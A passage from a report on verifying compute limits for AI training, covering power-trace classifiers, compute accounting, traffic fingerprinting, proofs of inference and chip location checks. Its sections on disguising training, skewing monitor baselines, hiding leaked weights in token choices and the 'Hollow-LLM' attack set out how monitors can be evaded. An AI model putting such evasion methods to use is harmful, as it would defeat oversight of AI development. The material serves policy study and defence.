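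Dishonest recordings can have the same effect. If training makes up about 5% of the threshold recordings, the threshold can rise far enough that the monitor misses the hidden run that most resembles declared work. If the recordings used to fit the model also include training, the monitor treats that training as normal. An inspector would therefore have to watch the reference being made, or control the machine while making it. One visit may not be enough. Kimpson built a reference from a few minutes of decode on one day, and the monitor then flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

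A verifier can test the monitor by running a known training job. The working monitor flagged every window of such training, while the one with the missing idle recordings flagged 0.17%, so a single test run would have exposed the fault. Ordinary training doesn't expose every fault, so the test job has to resemble the work that someone might plausibly hide. When the threshold recordings included a small amount of training, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but no longer caught the hidden run closest to declared work.

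An alarm, even from a working monitor, shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged a run that carried out the steps of training but discarded every update, so it trained nothing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

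### Timing a machine that nobody trusts

Outside probes need physical access, and built-in readings need trustworthy software. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) looked for measurements that might work without either, when the verifier doesn't trust the computer or the GPU. The verifier sends the chip a calculation that should take a known time and measures how long the answer takes. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer comes late.

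They tried several such puzzles, each testing a different part of the chip. In one, the verifier places a large block of random data in the GPU's memory and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a result that depends on the whole block. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, fetching it takes longer. On an H100 with a 60-gigabyte block, the difference was more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect. A 72-billion-parameter language model took up enough memory to push out part of the block and delay the answer.

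This method can show that a chip is busy or that something large occupies its memory. It does not show whether the chip is training a model, because Monfared and colleagues ran the puzzles only alongside inference. They also did not measure how often the method would miss heavy use or raise a false alarm, and they left the choice of thresholds to future work. Most of the puzzles run continuously, using power and slowing the customer's job. The memory test hardly slows the job, but it takes up most of an 80-gigabyte chip's memory, so it seems hard to use on chips rented out for large models.

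### Detection rates against disguised work

A customer with something to hide will disguise its training job. Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguises over five rounds, improving the classifier after each round. They then measured how well the classifier detected each family when trained without examples of it.

The average was 95.2% for disguises designed without knowledge of how the classifier worked. It fell to 92.2% with the final round included, in which the evader could study the previous version of the classifier. In that round, detection of unseen disguises ranged from 42.6% to 87% depending on the family of disguise, so the classifier missed more than half of the training hidden by the worst family. After the researchers retrained the classifier with examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time.

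Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways to disguise training. When their classifier had not seen a disguise before, it caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of them and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the mark left by the optimizer raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98%. They designed the rule for that disguise, so this result is little evidence that it would work on new ones.

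Kimpson's monitor flagged at least 99.9% of windows in each of the five disguises he tried. This result is hard to compare with those of the other two studies because he did not test the type of disguise that caused the most trouble in them, and none of his disguises adapted to the monitor.

The verifier seems to have the advantage against known disguises but to lose it to the evader when a disguise is new. Rahman and Tajdari released their classifier and invited others to attack it, which is a good way to find weaknesses. But a regulator that published the version it was using would give every customer the advantage that the evader had in the fifth round.

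Disguising training also reduced its speed by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. If the same slowdown applied to a run of 10^26 operations, the 69 million chip-hours needed on H100s at 40% utilisation would grow to between about 96 and 226 million. The developer would finish later and pay more, and the provider's records would show a much larger account. This might seriously deter a company racing to release its next model, but it would be less of a deterrent to a government with spare chips.

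### How many of the alerts would be false?

Even if a classifier is 98.2% accurate, a large share of its flags can be false when training is rare among the jobs it monitors. Suppose 50 of a provider's 1,000 jobs are training. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rates applied to whole jobs, the classifier would flag about 49 of the 50 training jobs (98.9% recall). It would also flag 3.06% of the other 950 jobs, or about 29, so about 37% of its flags would be false.

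| Share of jobs that are training | Flags per 1,000 jobs | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| 5% | 79 | 29 | 37% |
| 20% | 222 | 24 | 11% |
| 50% | 510 | 15 | 3% |

In the experiment, only about 3% of flags were false. The published rates imply that a little over half of the windows in the test were training, which is similar to the bottom row of the table. A cloud platform that mainly serves chatbots could be closer to the top row, although the real share of training is unknown and would differ between providers.

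Applying the rates to whole jobs is also a simplification. An inference job that runs for a day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, and at a false-positive rate of 3.06%, about 88 of them would be flagged by mistake. If every flagged window produced an alert, nearly every long job would eventually trigger one. A provider could instead issue an alert only when most of a job's windows are flagged. This would prevent false alerts from scattered errors, but not from errors concentrated in particular kinds of work, such as the prefill that one published classifier always mistook for training. Rahman and Tajdari do not report error rates for whole runs, so it isn't clear which kind of error would dominate.

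A raw alert is therefore a reason for a regulator to look more closely, not evidence of a violation. If the regulator received every alert directly, its staff would spend much of their time on innocent customers and learn about the business of companies that had done nothing reportable. Customers might also lose patience if more than a third of the inquiries were mistaken. Even the correct alerts would mostly concern small training jobs that no rule covers. If one of the 50 training jobs in the example were large enough to report, the regulator would receive 79 alerts to find that one job.

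The provider can narrow the list with records it already has. An account that has used 10,000 chip-hours cannot have trained a model that took 10^26 operations, so the provider could set it aside unless it might be part of a larger job. The remaining accounts could go through a second check. If that check had the same error rates as the classifier, and its errors were independent, fewer than 2% of the jobs flagged by both would be false positives. Real checks would probably do worse, because two sensors that both respond to power are likely to misclassify the same jobs. Re-running a sample of the declared work, or examining network records, would add more independent evidence.

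The regulator would also need to know how the provider set the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms, while a provider would want fewer to avoid bothering its customers. A provider free to choose the setting could truthfully report very few alerts while missing much of the training.

False alarms also increase with the number of sensors. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips with separate monitors would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Anyone monitoring a cluster would have to combine the signals before a person reviewed them.

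### From one machine to a whole cluster

Rahman and Tajdari's largest machine had eight chips, whereas Meta used 16,384 to train Llama 3.1 405B. Detection may become easier with scale, because thousands of chips that pause together produce a strong periodic signal. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, disguised training was also easier to detect on several chips (99.6% or more) than on one. But the evidence for whole clusters so far comes mainly from simulation.

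*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single meter on a data centre's electricity supply. The method looks for training's cycle of calculation and communication, which repeats about once a second, and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. With at least two meter readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. One meter for a whole building would be far cheaper than a probe on every chip, and the operator would not control it.

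A 1% false-alarm rate still means about three false alarms a day if every window is judged separately. The researchers therefore combined the evidence from successive windows and set a limit of one false alarm in 1,000 runs, however long the monitoring lasted. Under the strongest disguise they tried, up to 73% of individual windows escaped detection, but the combined test caught 87% of these runs within a day. In a small experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, this disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

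The simulation has not been checked against a real cluster. Its training part is based on published measurements, but the researchers had to design the inference part themselves. The method also works by detecting a regular rhythm, so large batches of inference could trigger it if they have a similar rhythm.

Real clusters may not show the rhythm so clearly. Jensen and colleagues built their system to smooth power swings before they reach the grid. A 10-kilowatt prototype turned sudden drops into gradual changes over 30 seconds or more. Such equipment could remove most of the one-second signal even if nobody meant to hide anything. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing another meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips. If the smoothing equipment is inside the racks, the verifier would again need sensors close to the machines.

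Even measurements reported honestly need calibration at this scale. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a Meta site with 83,000 chips where the power supplies in the racks consistently overstated consumption, so the engineers relied on sensors further up the supply line. Companies that run large clusters clearly have the data a realistic test would need, but *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), which introduces an open collection of power recordings, notes that such recordings usually remain isolated or unreleased.

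Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, used one-second readings of the kind grid operators already collect to detect training jobs spread across several sites. They too worked with a simulated grid, and their purpose was to prevent grid instability, not to check compliance. The size of a site's electricity load is less informative. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW, and that figure alone does not identify it as an AI data centre.

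### Which training run is it?

The chip-level experiments also used smaller models than those a regulator would worry about most. The largest model had 70 billion parameters in Rahman and Tajdari's training runs, 21 billion in Gargiulo and Kulp's, and 168 million in Kimpson's. None of the experiments tested the mix of customers found on a cloud platform. Rahman and Tajdari list inference for many simultaneous users among the gaps in their data. Kimpson did not test one probe on several chips at once, and he does not know how quickly the reference would have to grow if an operator served many models under changing demand.

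Another gap is that none of the three chip-level experiments lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training workloads, although developers now use it heavily. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating answers and updating the model, so its trace might resemble a mixture of inference and training.

The distinction that matters most in law, between fine-tuning an existing model for a few hours and training a new one for months, may be the hardest to measure. Both involve backward passes and optimizer steps, so the classifiers correctly label both as "training", but a reporting threshold depends on how many operations went into one model. The simulated data-centre meter would have the same difficulty, since permitted fine-tuning produces its own periodic signal. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot determine which run a signal belongs to or how large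 that run is.

A verifier cannot reliably work out how much computation was done from total electricity use, because the energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the values involved and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator can change. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these effects on Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much hidden computation a verifier might be unable to rule out even with a perfect power meter. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. In the most favourable case, where the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, it fell to 5.9% of capacity. If that fraction also held for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the operator could hide about 1.8 × 10^26 operations in a year, more than the former US reporting threshold.

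## Can declared work be checked without revealing it?

Compute accounting starts from the operator's declaration because the operator knows which model the chips are training and how large the run is, which meter readings don't show. The verifier checks a random sample of the declared jobs and compares the total computation of all declared jobs with the chips' capacity. If the checks run in a secured facility or use cryptography, the verifier doesn't need to see the code, data or model weights.

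### Snapshots of a model in training

Much of this approach goes back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). A large model doesn't fit into one chip's memory, so during training each chip holds a share of the weights and updates it at every step. Shavit proposed that each chip's firmware, its built-in software, occasionally freeze the chip, copy those weights to the operator's own storage and save a hash of them for inspectors. A hash is a short number calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash or find a different file with the same hash. The firmware has to choose the moment at random, because an operator that knew it in advance could swap in other weights.

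The operator would also keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When an inspector found a hash of a model's weights on a chip, the operator would have to produce a transcript that leads to exactly those weights. Shavit considers it plausible that nobody could invent a convincing false transcript, but leaves this for further research.

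Inspectors could check only a sample of chips, because one incriminating snapshot is enough to reveal a violation. Suppose the limit is 1.27 × 10^26 operations, and an operator performs twice that many within 30 days. Even at peak speed, the excess alone would occupy about 49,000 H100s for the whole period. If each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average, each of those 49,000 would have a 95% chance of holding evidence by the end. Shavit calculates that about 60 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching such a run in a fleet of 100,000. For a limit of about 10^25 operations, 771 inspections would be needed, because a smaller run leaves traces on fewer chips.

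Shavit also estimated how many inspectors this would take worldwide. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching runs of 10^25 operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that means 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The assumed stock is almost twice Epoch AI's estimate of today's world total, so growth in the stock has not made the estimate too low. The estimate also assumes that every chip has suitable firmware, which older chips may lack. The firmware can't reliably tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips until somebody solves that problem.

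### Compute accounting step by step

The operator first registers the type, serial number and location of each of its chips. The verifier can then calculate the fleet's total capacity and visit a random sample of the chips to confirm their registered locations. Shavit notes that checking serial numbers also shows whether the operator has secretly resold a chip.

For every work period, such as one machine for one hour, the operator records the job, the code, the data, the model version and the result. It keeps these records and gives the verifier only their hashes. This is called a cryptographic commitment. The operator has not revealed the records yet, but can no longer change one without changing its hash.

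Once the verifier has the hashes, it picks some periods at random. The operator must then produce the matching records for a confidential check of whether the declared job leads to the declared result.

The last step is to compare the declared total with capacity. For example, an operator with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If it declares 40 million for permitted training, 25 million for answering users and 5 million for idle time and repairs, 2 million are unexplained. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform 2.9 × 10^24 operations in those hours, well below the EU's 10^25 threshold.

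The operator could still hide a large run by overstating how much computing the permitted training needed. If it declared 40 million chip-hours for training that needed only 32 million, the other 8 million would be enough for 1.15 × 10^25 operations. To detect this, the verifier must confirm that the training took place and also know how long it should have taken on that cluster. Engineers cannot yet estimate this reliably for any job an operator might declare. Idle time is easier to confirm from power readings.

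### Six layers of evidence

Shavit's scheme relies on firmware in the chip. Scher and Thiergart explored an alternative outside the chip, in which networking equipment would cap the speed at which chips exchange data, so that a cluster could do some kinds of work but not others. Large training runs need much faster links between chips than inference does, so a low cap would hinder training while leaving a chatbot service running. This avoids checking each job, but it doesn't suit a cluster whose owner is allowed to train some models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as one of the foundations of its own design.

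*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines these approaches into a fuller plan, based on the literature and 18 expert interviews. It divides verification into four tasks: confirming that declared jobs ran as described, confirming that those jobs were allowed under the rules, accounting for all use of known data centres, and ruling out hidden data centres. The plan has six "layers" of verification, each of which could cover all four tasks if fully built.

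| Layer | What it could catch | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Code, models or data that differ from the declaration | Some features are common, but others need development and insecure chips might need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared job | Engineers could add taps to existing clusters, but the analysis is unsolved and the strongest versions need new hardware |
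| Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, combined with re-running | Computation beyond the declared total | Engineers could add sensors to existing sites, but the verifier also needs a secure cluster and better estimates of normal use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything staff know about, including hidden sites | Could start soon, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
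| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Has precedents, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | False declarations and hidden sites | States already do this, but outsiders can hardly check the findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the three technical layers until research advances substantially. An agreement signed now would therefore have to rely mostly on insiders who disclose information and on spies.

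They describe the layers as largely independent, but some can fail for the same reason, and those add little to each other. Network taps and outside sensors both need a secure cluster to analyse their data, and a government that can silence a company's staff weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

### How many jobs does the verifier have to check?

Let f be the share of work periods that the operator has falsely declared, and n the number the verifier checks at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on an honest period. The chance that all n do so is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of catching at least one false declaration is:

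P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 1% and n = 300, this is about 95%.

| Share falsely declared | Chance of catching at least one with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | More than 99.99% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false periods, so fleet size matters only because the same hidden run is a smaller share of a larger fleet. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations would take up 7.9% of a year's chip-hours on 100,000 H100s, and checking 37 single chip-hours would give a 95% chance of finding part of it. On a fleet as large as OpenAI's, with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the verifier would need to check about 640 of the year's nearly 15 billion chip-hours for the same chance.

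These small numbers hold only if the list contains every period in which the registered chips could have worked, because the verifier can't sample a missing record. The periods must also cover equal numbers of chip-hours, or the verifier must weight them by chip-hours. Otherwise, the operator could put all its hidden work into one entry covering a month on 10,000 chips, which would be no more likely to be sampled than an entry covering an hour on one chip.

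The choice must be random across the whole fleet and the whole period. Three hundred hours from one machine give much less information than 300 spread across the fleet and the year, because a hidden run might never have used that machine. The operator must also be unable to predict or influence the choice. If it could generate samples privately and submit only a favourable one, it would need about 20 attempts on average to find a set of 300 that missed all the false 1%. This is a practical problem for automated schemes that derive the sample from the commitment itself. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that the search took 12.5 milliseconds for one such scheme. Using an outside random number that nobody knows before the commitment prevents such a search.

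The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a false declaration. If it does so only half the time, the 95% falls to 78%. Hardware faults can also make honest records fail their checks. If this happens to one honest record in 1,000, a completely honest operator has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 checks, so the verifier would need a second test before accusing anyone.

If every check succeeds, the verifier can conclude that an operator with at least 1% false declarations would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the operator is honest. An operator with 0.1% false declarations would usually have passed too.

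### Re-running a sampled job

Re-running the job is the most direct check. The verifier can't do this on the operator's machines, which might be rigged, and the operator won't hand its model to the verifier. Baker and colleagues therefore propose "trusted clusters", small groups of chips that both sides can physically secure. The operator brings in the committed records, the cluster repeats the job and compares the outcome with those records, and only the result of the comparison leaves the cluster.

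A verifier can check training by starting from one saved version of the model, repeating a stretch of training and seeing whether this produces the next saved version. Repeating the entire run would not work. Shavit points out that it would cost as much as the original training, expose the developer's data and be complicated by small differences between runs. For inference, the verifier can feed in the recorded prompt and check that the model gives the recorded answer. Code or data could still be made specifically to pass these partial checks, and Baker and colleagues list testing for this as an open problem.

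Small numerical differences can lead to large differences in output. Chips round the result of every addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The order can change with the software and with the number of requests a chip handles at once. In a language model, a tiny difference may decide which of two almost equally likely tokens comes next, and every later token depends on that choice.

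One remedy is to accept small deviations. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores compact hashes of a model's intermediate results in a form that tolerates them. In the paper's tests, the method detected changed models, prompts and number formats without error, even across different types of GPU. Song objects that such methods require the verifier to have the model's weights and the full prompt, which a customer of a closed AI service never has. This objection matters less in a trusted cluster, where the operator would supply both.

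Tolerance also lets a dishonest operator hide messages by encoding them in its choice among answers that would all pass the check. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this method can carry about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

The alternative is to make the repetition exact. Inference can already give bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware, the software and the number of simultaneous requests are the same, and DeepSeek has published software that removes the need to match the number of requests. The operator would have to log these conditions, including how it divided the model among chips, and the verifier would need the same hardware or an accurate simulation of it. This seems manageable for a chatbot's answer but is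 harder for a stretch of training on 16,000 chips. A small trusted cluster could perhaps repeat that training only by dividing the work differently, which would change the rounding.

### Fingerprinting all traffic in and out of a cluster

Re-running shows whether a record is consistent, but the operator wrote the record and could have falsified it. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed a way to tie the record to everything that enters and leaves the data centre, which the operator can't edit without being noticed.

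One proposal would place a gateway device where the building's internal network meets the outside world. The device would hash the content of all messages, such as users' prompts and the model's answers, and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator would store the messages. Months later, the verifier could pick a hash at random, and the operator would have to bring the matching data to a secure facility and show that a declared job produced it. If an operator misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 such challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing the misreporting.

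A message can also carry hidden information in its header or timing. The device therefore overwrites the free fields in the header with random numbers and releases messages on a fixed schedule. If either side alone chose those numbers, it could use them to send a hidden signal, so each side commits to a number before both reveal them, and the device combines the two.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built, which is an advantage because getting two rival states to trust the same chip would be very difficult. Passive splitters on the optical fibres give each side a copy of the light signal, with no way to interfere with the other's copy. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the operator didn't alter them on the way. But the verifier still needs guards or inspectors on site to make sure the building has no other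 connection, such as a hidden radio link.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with materials costing less than the labour. They expect storage to be a negligible part of a data centre's costs. Nobody has yet tested the full design. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. The researchers point out that similar equipment already runs at such speeds.

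The device makes it hard to get the results of a hidden job out, though an operator can still run one. This restricts a secretly trained model quite strongly, because either its weights or its answers would have to pass through the gateway. The restriction is weaker when the result is short, such as the answer to one military question. And as long as re-running tolerates small deviations, an operator can still use the 40 megabits a second to send data out. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to exact re-running to close that gap, and to further taps and accounting for the chips' time to detect hidden jobs inside the building.

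### Proving that a given model gave a given answer

Cryptography can be used to check a job without repeating any of it. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, an open-source prototype that its Frontier Red Team built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It can then attach a proof to an answer. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof can check on an ordinary processor that the committed model produced that answer from that prompt.

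Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta that uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives most of the figures.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
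| Speed of generating proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Preparation | 39 minutes, which then covers about 16 million requests |
| GPU time | 70 to 95 times that of ordinary processing of the same text |

FlashProve's rate works out to about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove the same number with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

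Proving every answer would still take far too much computation for a commercial service, but proving a random sample is practical and is enough for a verifier. At the published rates, generating proofs for 300 randomly chosen requests of 1,024 tokens would take about 47 minutes on one H100. The proofs would fill 5.6 GB, and the verifier could check them in about an hour and a half.

A bigger limitation of FlashProve is what its proof covers. By default, it shows only which single token the model ranks highest after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting covers every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check the random choices that chatbots normally make between likely tokens, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the shortened version passes as complete. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) mentions these limits in a comparison with a competing system.

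The proof also applies to a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, because exact proofs can't allow for the rounding differences described above. Commercial services don't normally run such a version. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. This is consistent with a figure Solberg cites, that FlashProve's version and the 16-bit model disagreed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts. If disagreements were independent, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout. A regulator that wanted proofs of real answers would have to require providers to serve the whole-number version, or accept a looser match.

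Two other systems avoid some of these limits but have others. Solberg's Sable proves a whole reply, including the random choices, and handles texts of up to 16,384 tokens, but it takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Its proofs also leak information, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so it suits openly available models. Song's FlashProve-Next leaves the provider's normal software in place and proves only a random sample of the calculations behind each answer. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering this allowance to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

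*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to a record of the whole calculation and reveals only randomly chosen paths through it. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this cut the time to generate a proof from minutes to milliseconds, but it leaves a chance that cheating goes undetected.

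PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's suggestion that such proofs could help verify "compliance with AI pacing requirements", meaning limits on the speed of AI development. They would help check that a company follows a rule to serve only approved models, but they are much less useful for checking a limit on training, because FlashProve's proofs cover a model's answers and not how the developer made the model.

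A proof also doesn't reveal what any chip was doing. Song states that FlashProve-Next proves possession of a valid calculation, not which GPU carried it out, and the same is true of FlashProve. A provider could produce valid proofs for thousands of answers while the rest of its chips trained a forbidden model. The answers may also have taken less computation than the model's size suggests. In an attack Song calls Hollow-LLM, most of a model's hidden weights are zero or follow a simple pattern, so the model looks large and its proofs are valid, but it needs little computation to run. An operator could declare the computation a normal model of that size would need and use the difference for something else.

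### Undeclared chips

The methods therefore cover different parts of a declaration, and none of them covers all of it.

| Claim | Compute accounting with sampled re-running | Traffic fingerprints | Proof of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | No | No | No |
| Amount of computation | Yes, if the verifier knows how long each job should take | No | No |
| Type of work | Yes | Only with re-running | Inference only |
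| Which model, data and safety tests | Yes, for sampled jobs | Only with re-running | The model only |
| No other work on registered chips | Within the margin of error of the accounts | Only limits what can leave | No |
| No unregistered chips | No | No | No |

The last row describes the most serious gap for an agreement between states. Random visits can reveal that registered chips have gone missing. If an operator had moved 10,000 chips out of a fleet of 1.7 million, checking 300 serial numbers at random would have an 83% chance of revealing at least one missing chip. But chips that were never registered can't appear in the sample, however large it is.

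Ten thousand H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations within a year, yet they make up only 0.06% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total. If a world register of chips were 99.9% complete, the roughly 16,000 missing chips could finish the same run in about six months if one actor had them all.

Shavit proposed tracking chips from the factory, which is feasible because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. This would work best for future production, since hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use when Shavit wrote in 2023, and governments may not be able to find them all. Baker and colleagues rely more on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services to find hidden data centres, with satellite images as a supplement. They limit their plan to the use of thousands of chips over several months. This is sensible because a site of that size needs a building,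 several megawatts of power and a staff who know it exists.

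## What could the chips themselves report or enforce?

An AI chip could help a verifier by identifying itself, reporting its approximate location, counting its operations, or running only when authorised. This evidence would come from the chip rather than the operator's files, so it could also help where an AI company runs its own data centre and no independent provider keeps records. Chips that can identify themselves are already on sale, but chips that reliably meter or restrict training exist only as designs.

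### A signature from inside the chip

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity or the software it runs. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses it to sign its statements. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. The verifier puts a fresh random number in each request so that the operator can't replay an old answer.

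Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service checks that a chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered, according to a technical post the company published in May 2026. A small program on the customer's machine requests measurements of the chip's firmware and settings. The chip signs the measurements, and the program sends them to an Nvidia server, which compares them with the values expected for that firmware. The server returns a pass or a fail, once a day or whenever the customer asks. A pass doesn't show who used the chip or what they computed.

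Attestation could in principle cover the workload too. If the chip signed a record of the code and data in its protected area, a developer might prove that it had run a particular safety test, or kept a training run below a limit, without revealing the model. Ansari rates this as needing more research, partly because confidential computing on GPUs did not at the time support jobs spread across several chips. Intel's documentation now lists attestation of several GPUs at once for Nvidia's H100 and B200, but covering a large training run would still require extending that support to thousands of chips.

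The obvious objection is that someone will find a security hole. Researchers repeatedly broke SGX, an earlier protected area in Intel's processors, and Ansari treats that history as a warning. The owner of a data centre can also open the chips or measure their power draw while they work. One partial answer is to give every chip its own key, so that an operator who extracts one key can imitate only one chip. This helps a lot if each extraction takes weeks in a laboratory, but much less if a software attack works on every chip of the same model.

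### Bounding the distance with the speed of light

A signed reply can also show roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place, the landmark, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed answer takes to arrive. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

d ≤ 300 × t / 2

Here d is the distance in kilometres and t is the delay in milliseconds. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back.

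Suppose an operator declares that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark there receives the chip's answer after 8 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 1,200 km away, because light could not make a longer round trip in that time. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. Light travels about a third slower in glass fibre, so a realistic limit for this chip is about 800 km, and an answer from Hainan would realistically take about 20 milliseconds.

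An operator can delay a chip's answer but can't speed it up, so a smuggled chip can't appear closer to the landmark than it is. A slow answer, however, proves little about where the chip is. If network congestion had increased the response time from 8 milliseconds to 15, the distance limit would have been 2,250 km, and the verifier could not have ruled out Hainan without trying again or using another landmark.

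*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that this method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. Ansari cites its estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). With that accuracy, a check could not always tell whether a chip was in Singapore or in Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

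Internet addresses are easier to collect but are weaker evidence of a chip's location. In October 2026, the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 chips behind addresses that appeared to be in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. Lava warned that the chips might be elsewhere, because an operator can route traffic through another country.

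CSET compared several ways to check a chip's location, including measuring how long the chip takes to reply, GPS, inventory software, and inspections in person, by video and by mail. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, discussed the results in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Only the reply-delay method and in-person inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the reply-delay method. Even so, Feldgoise said the reply-delay method had serious limitations, and he would reserve inspections for following up suspicious cases.

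A smuggler could also keep the chip offline. A missing response is informative only if the verifier knows the chip exists and expects it to respond, which is why IAPS recommends combining location checks with a central chip registry. Even then, the chip may have failed or be sitting in a warehouse, so a missing response would give an inspector a reason to visit but would not prove smuggling.

### Counting operations on the chip

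A provider's bill gives only a rough estimate of how many operations the chips performed. A reliable meter on each chip would replace that estimate with a single figure, whatever number format the customer used.

The cheapest way to build such a meter is to adapt counters already on chips. The H100 can count its floating-point operations, instructions and memory accesses. But engineers designed these counters to find faults, and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest option against a dishonest operator, though good enough for domestic rules where providers cooperate.

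James Petrie, a researcher on hardware security, proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip instead. Each would hold an allowance that falls as the chip works. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, or half a percent. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks rather than one, but each would be exposed on the chip's surface, with no shared protective casing.

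A meter alone, like a bill, can't show what the operations were for, or whether 10,000 chips worked on one model or 500. Chips would need to exchange signed records about the job they shared, which requires a more complex design.

### Licences that run out

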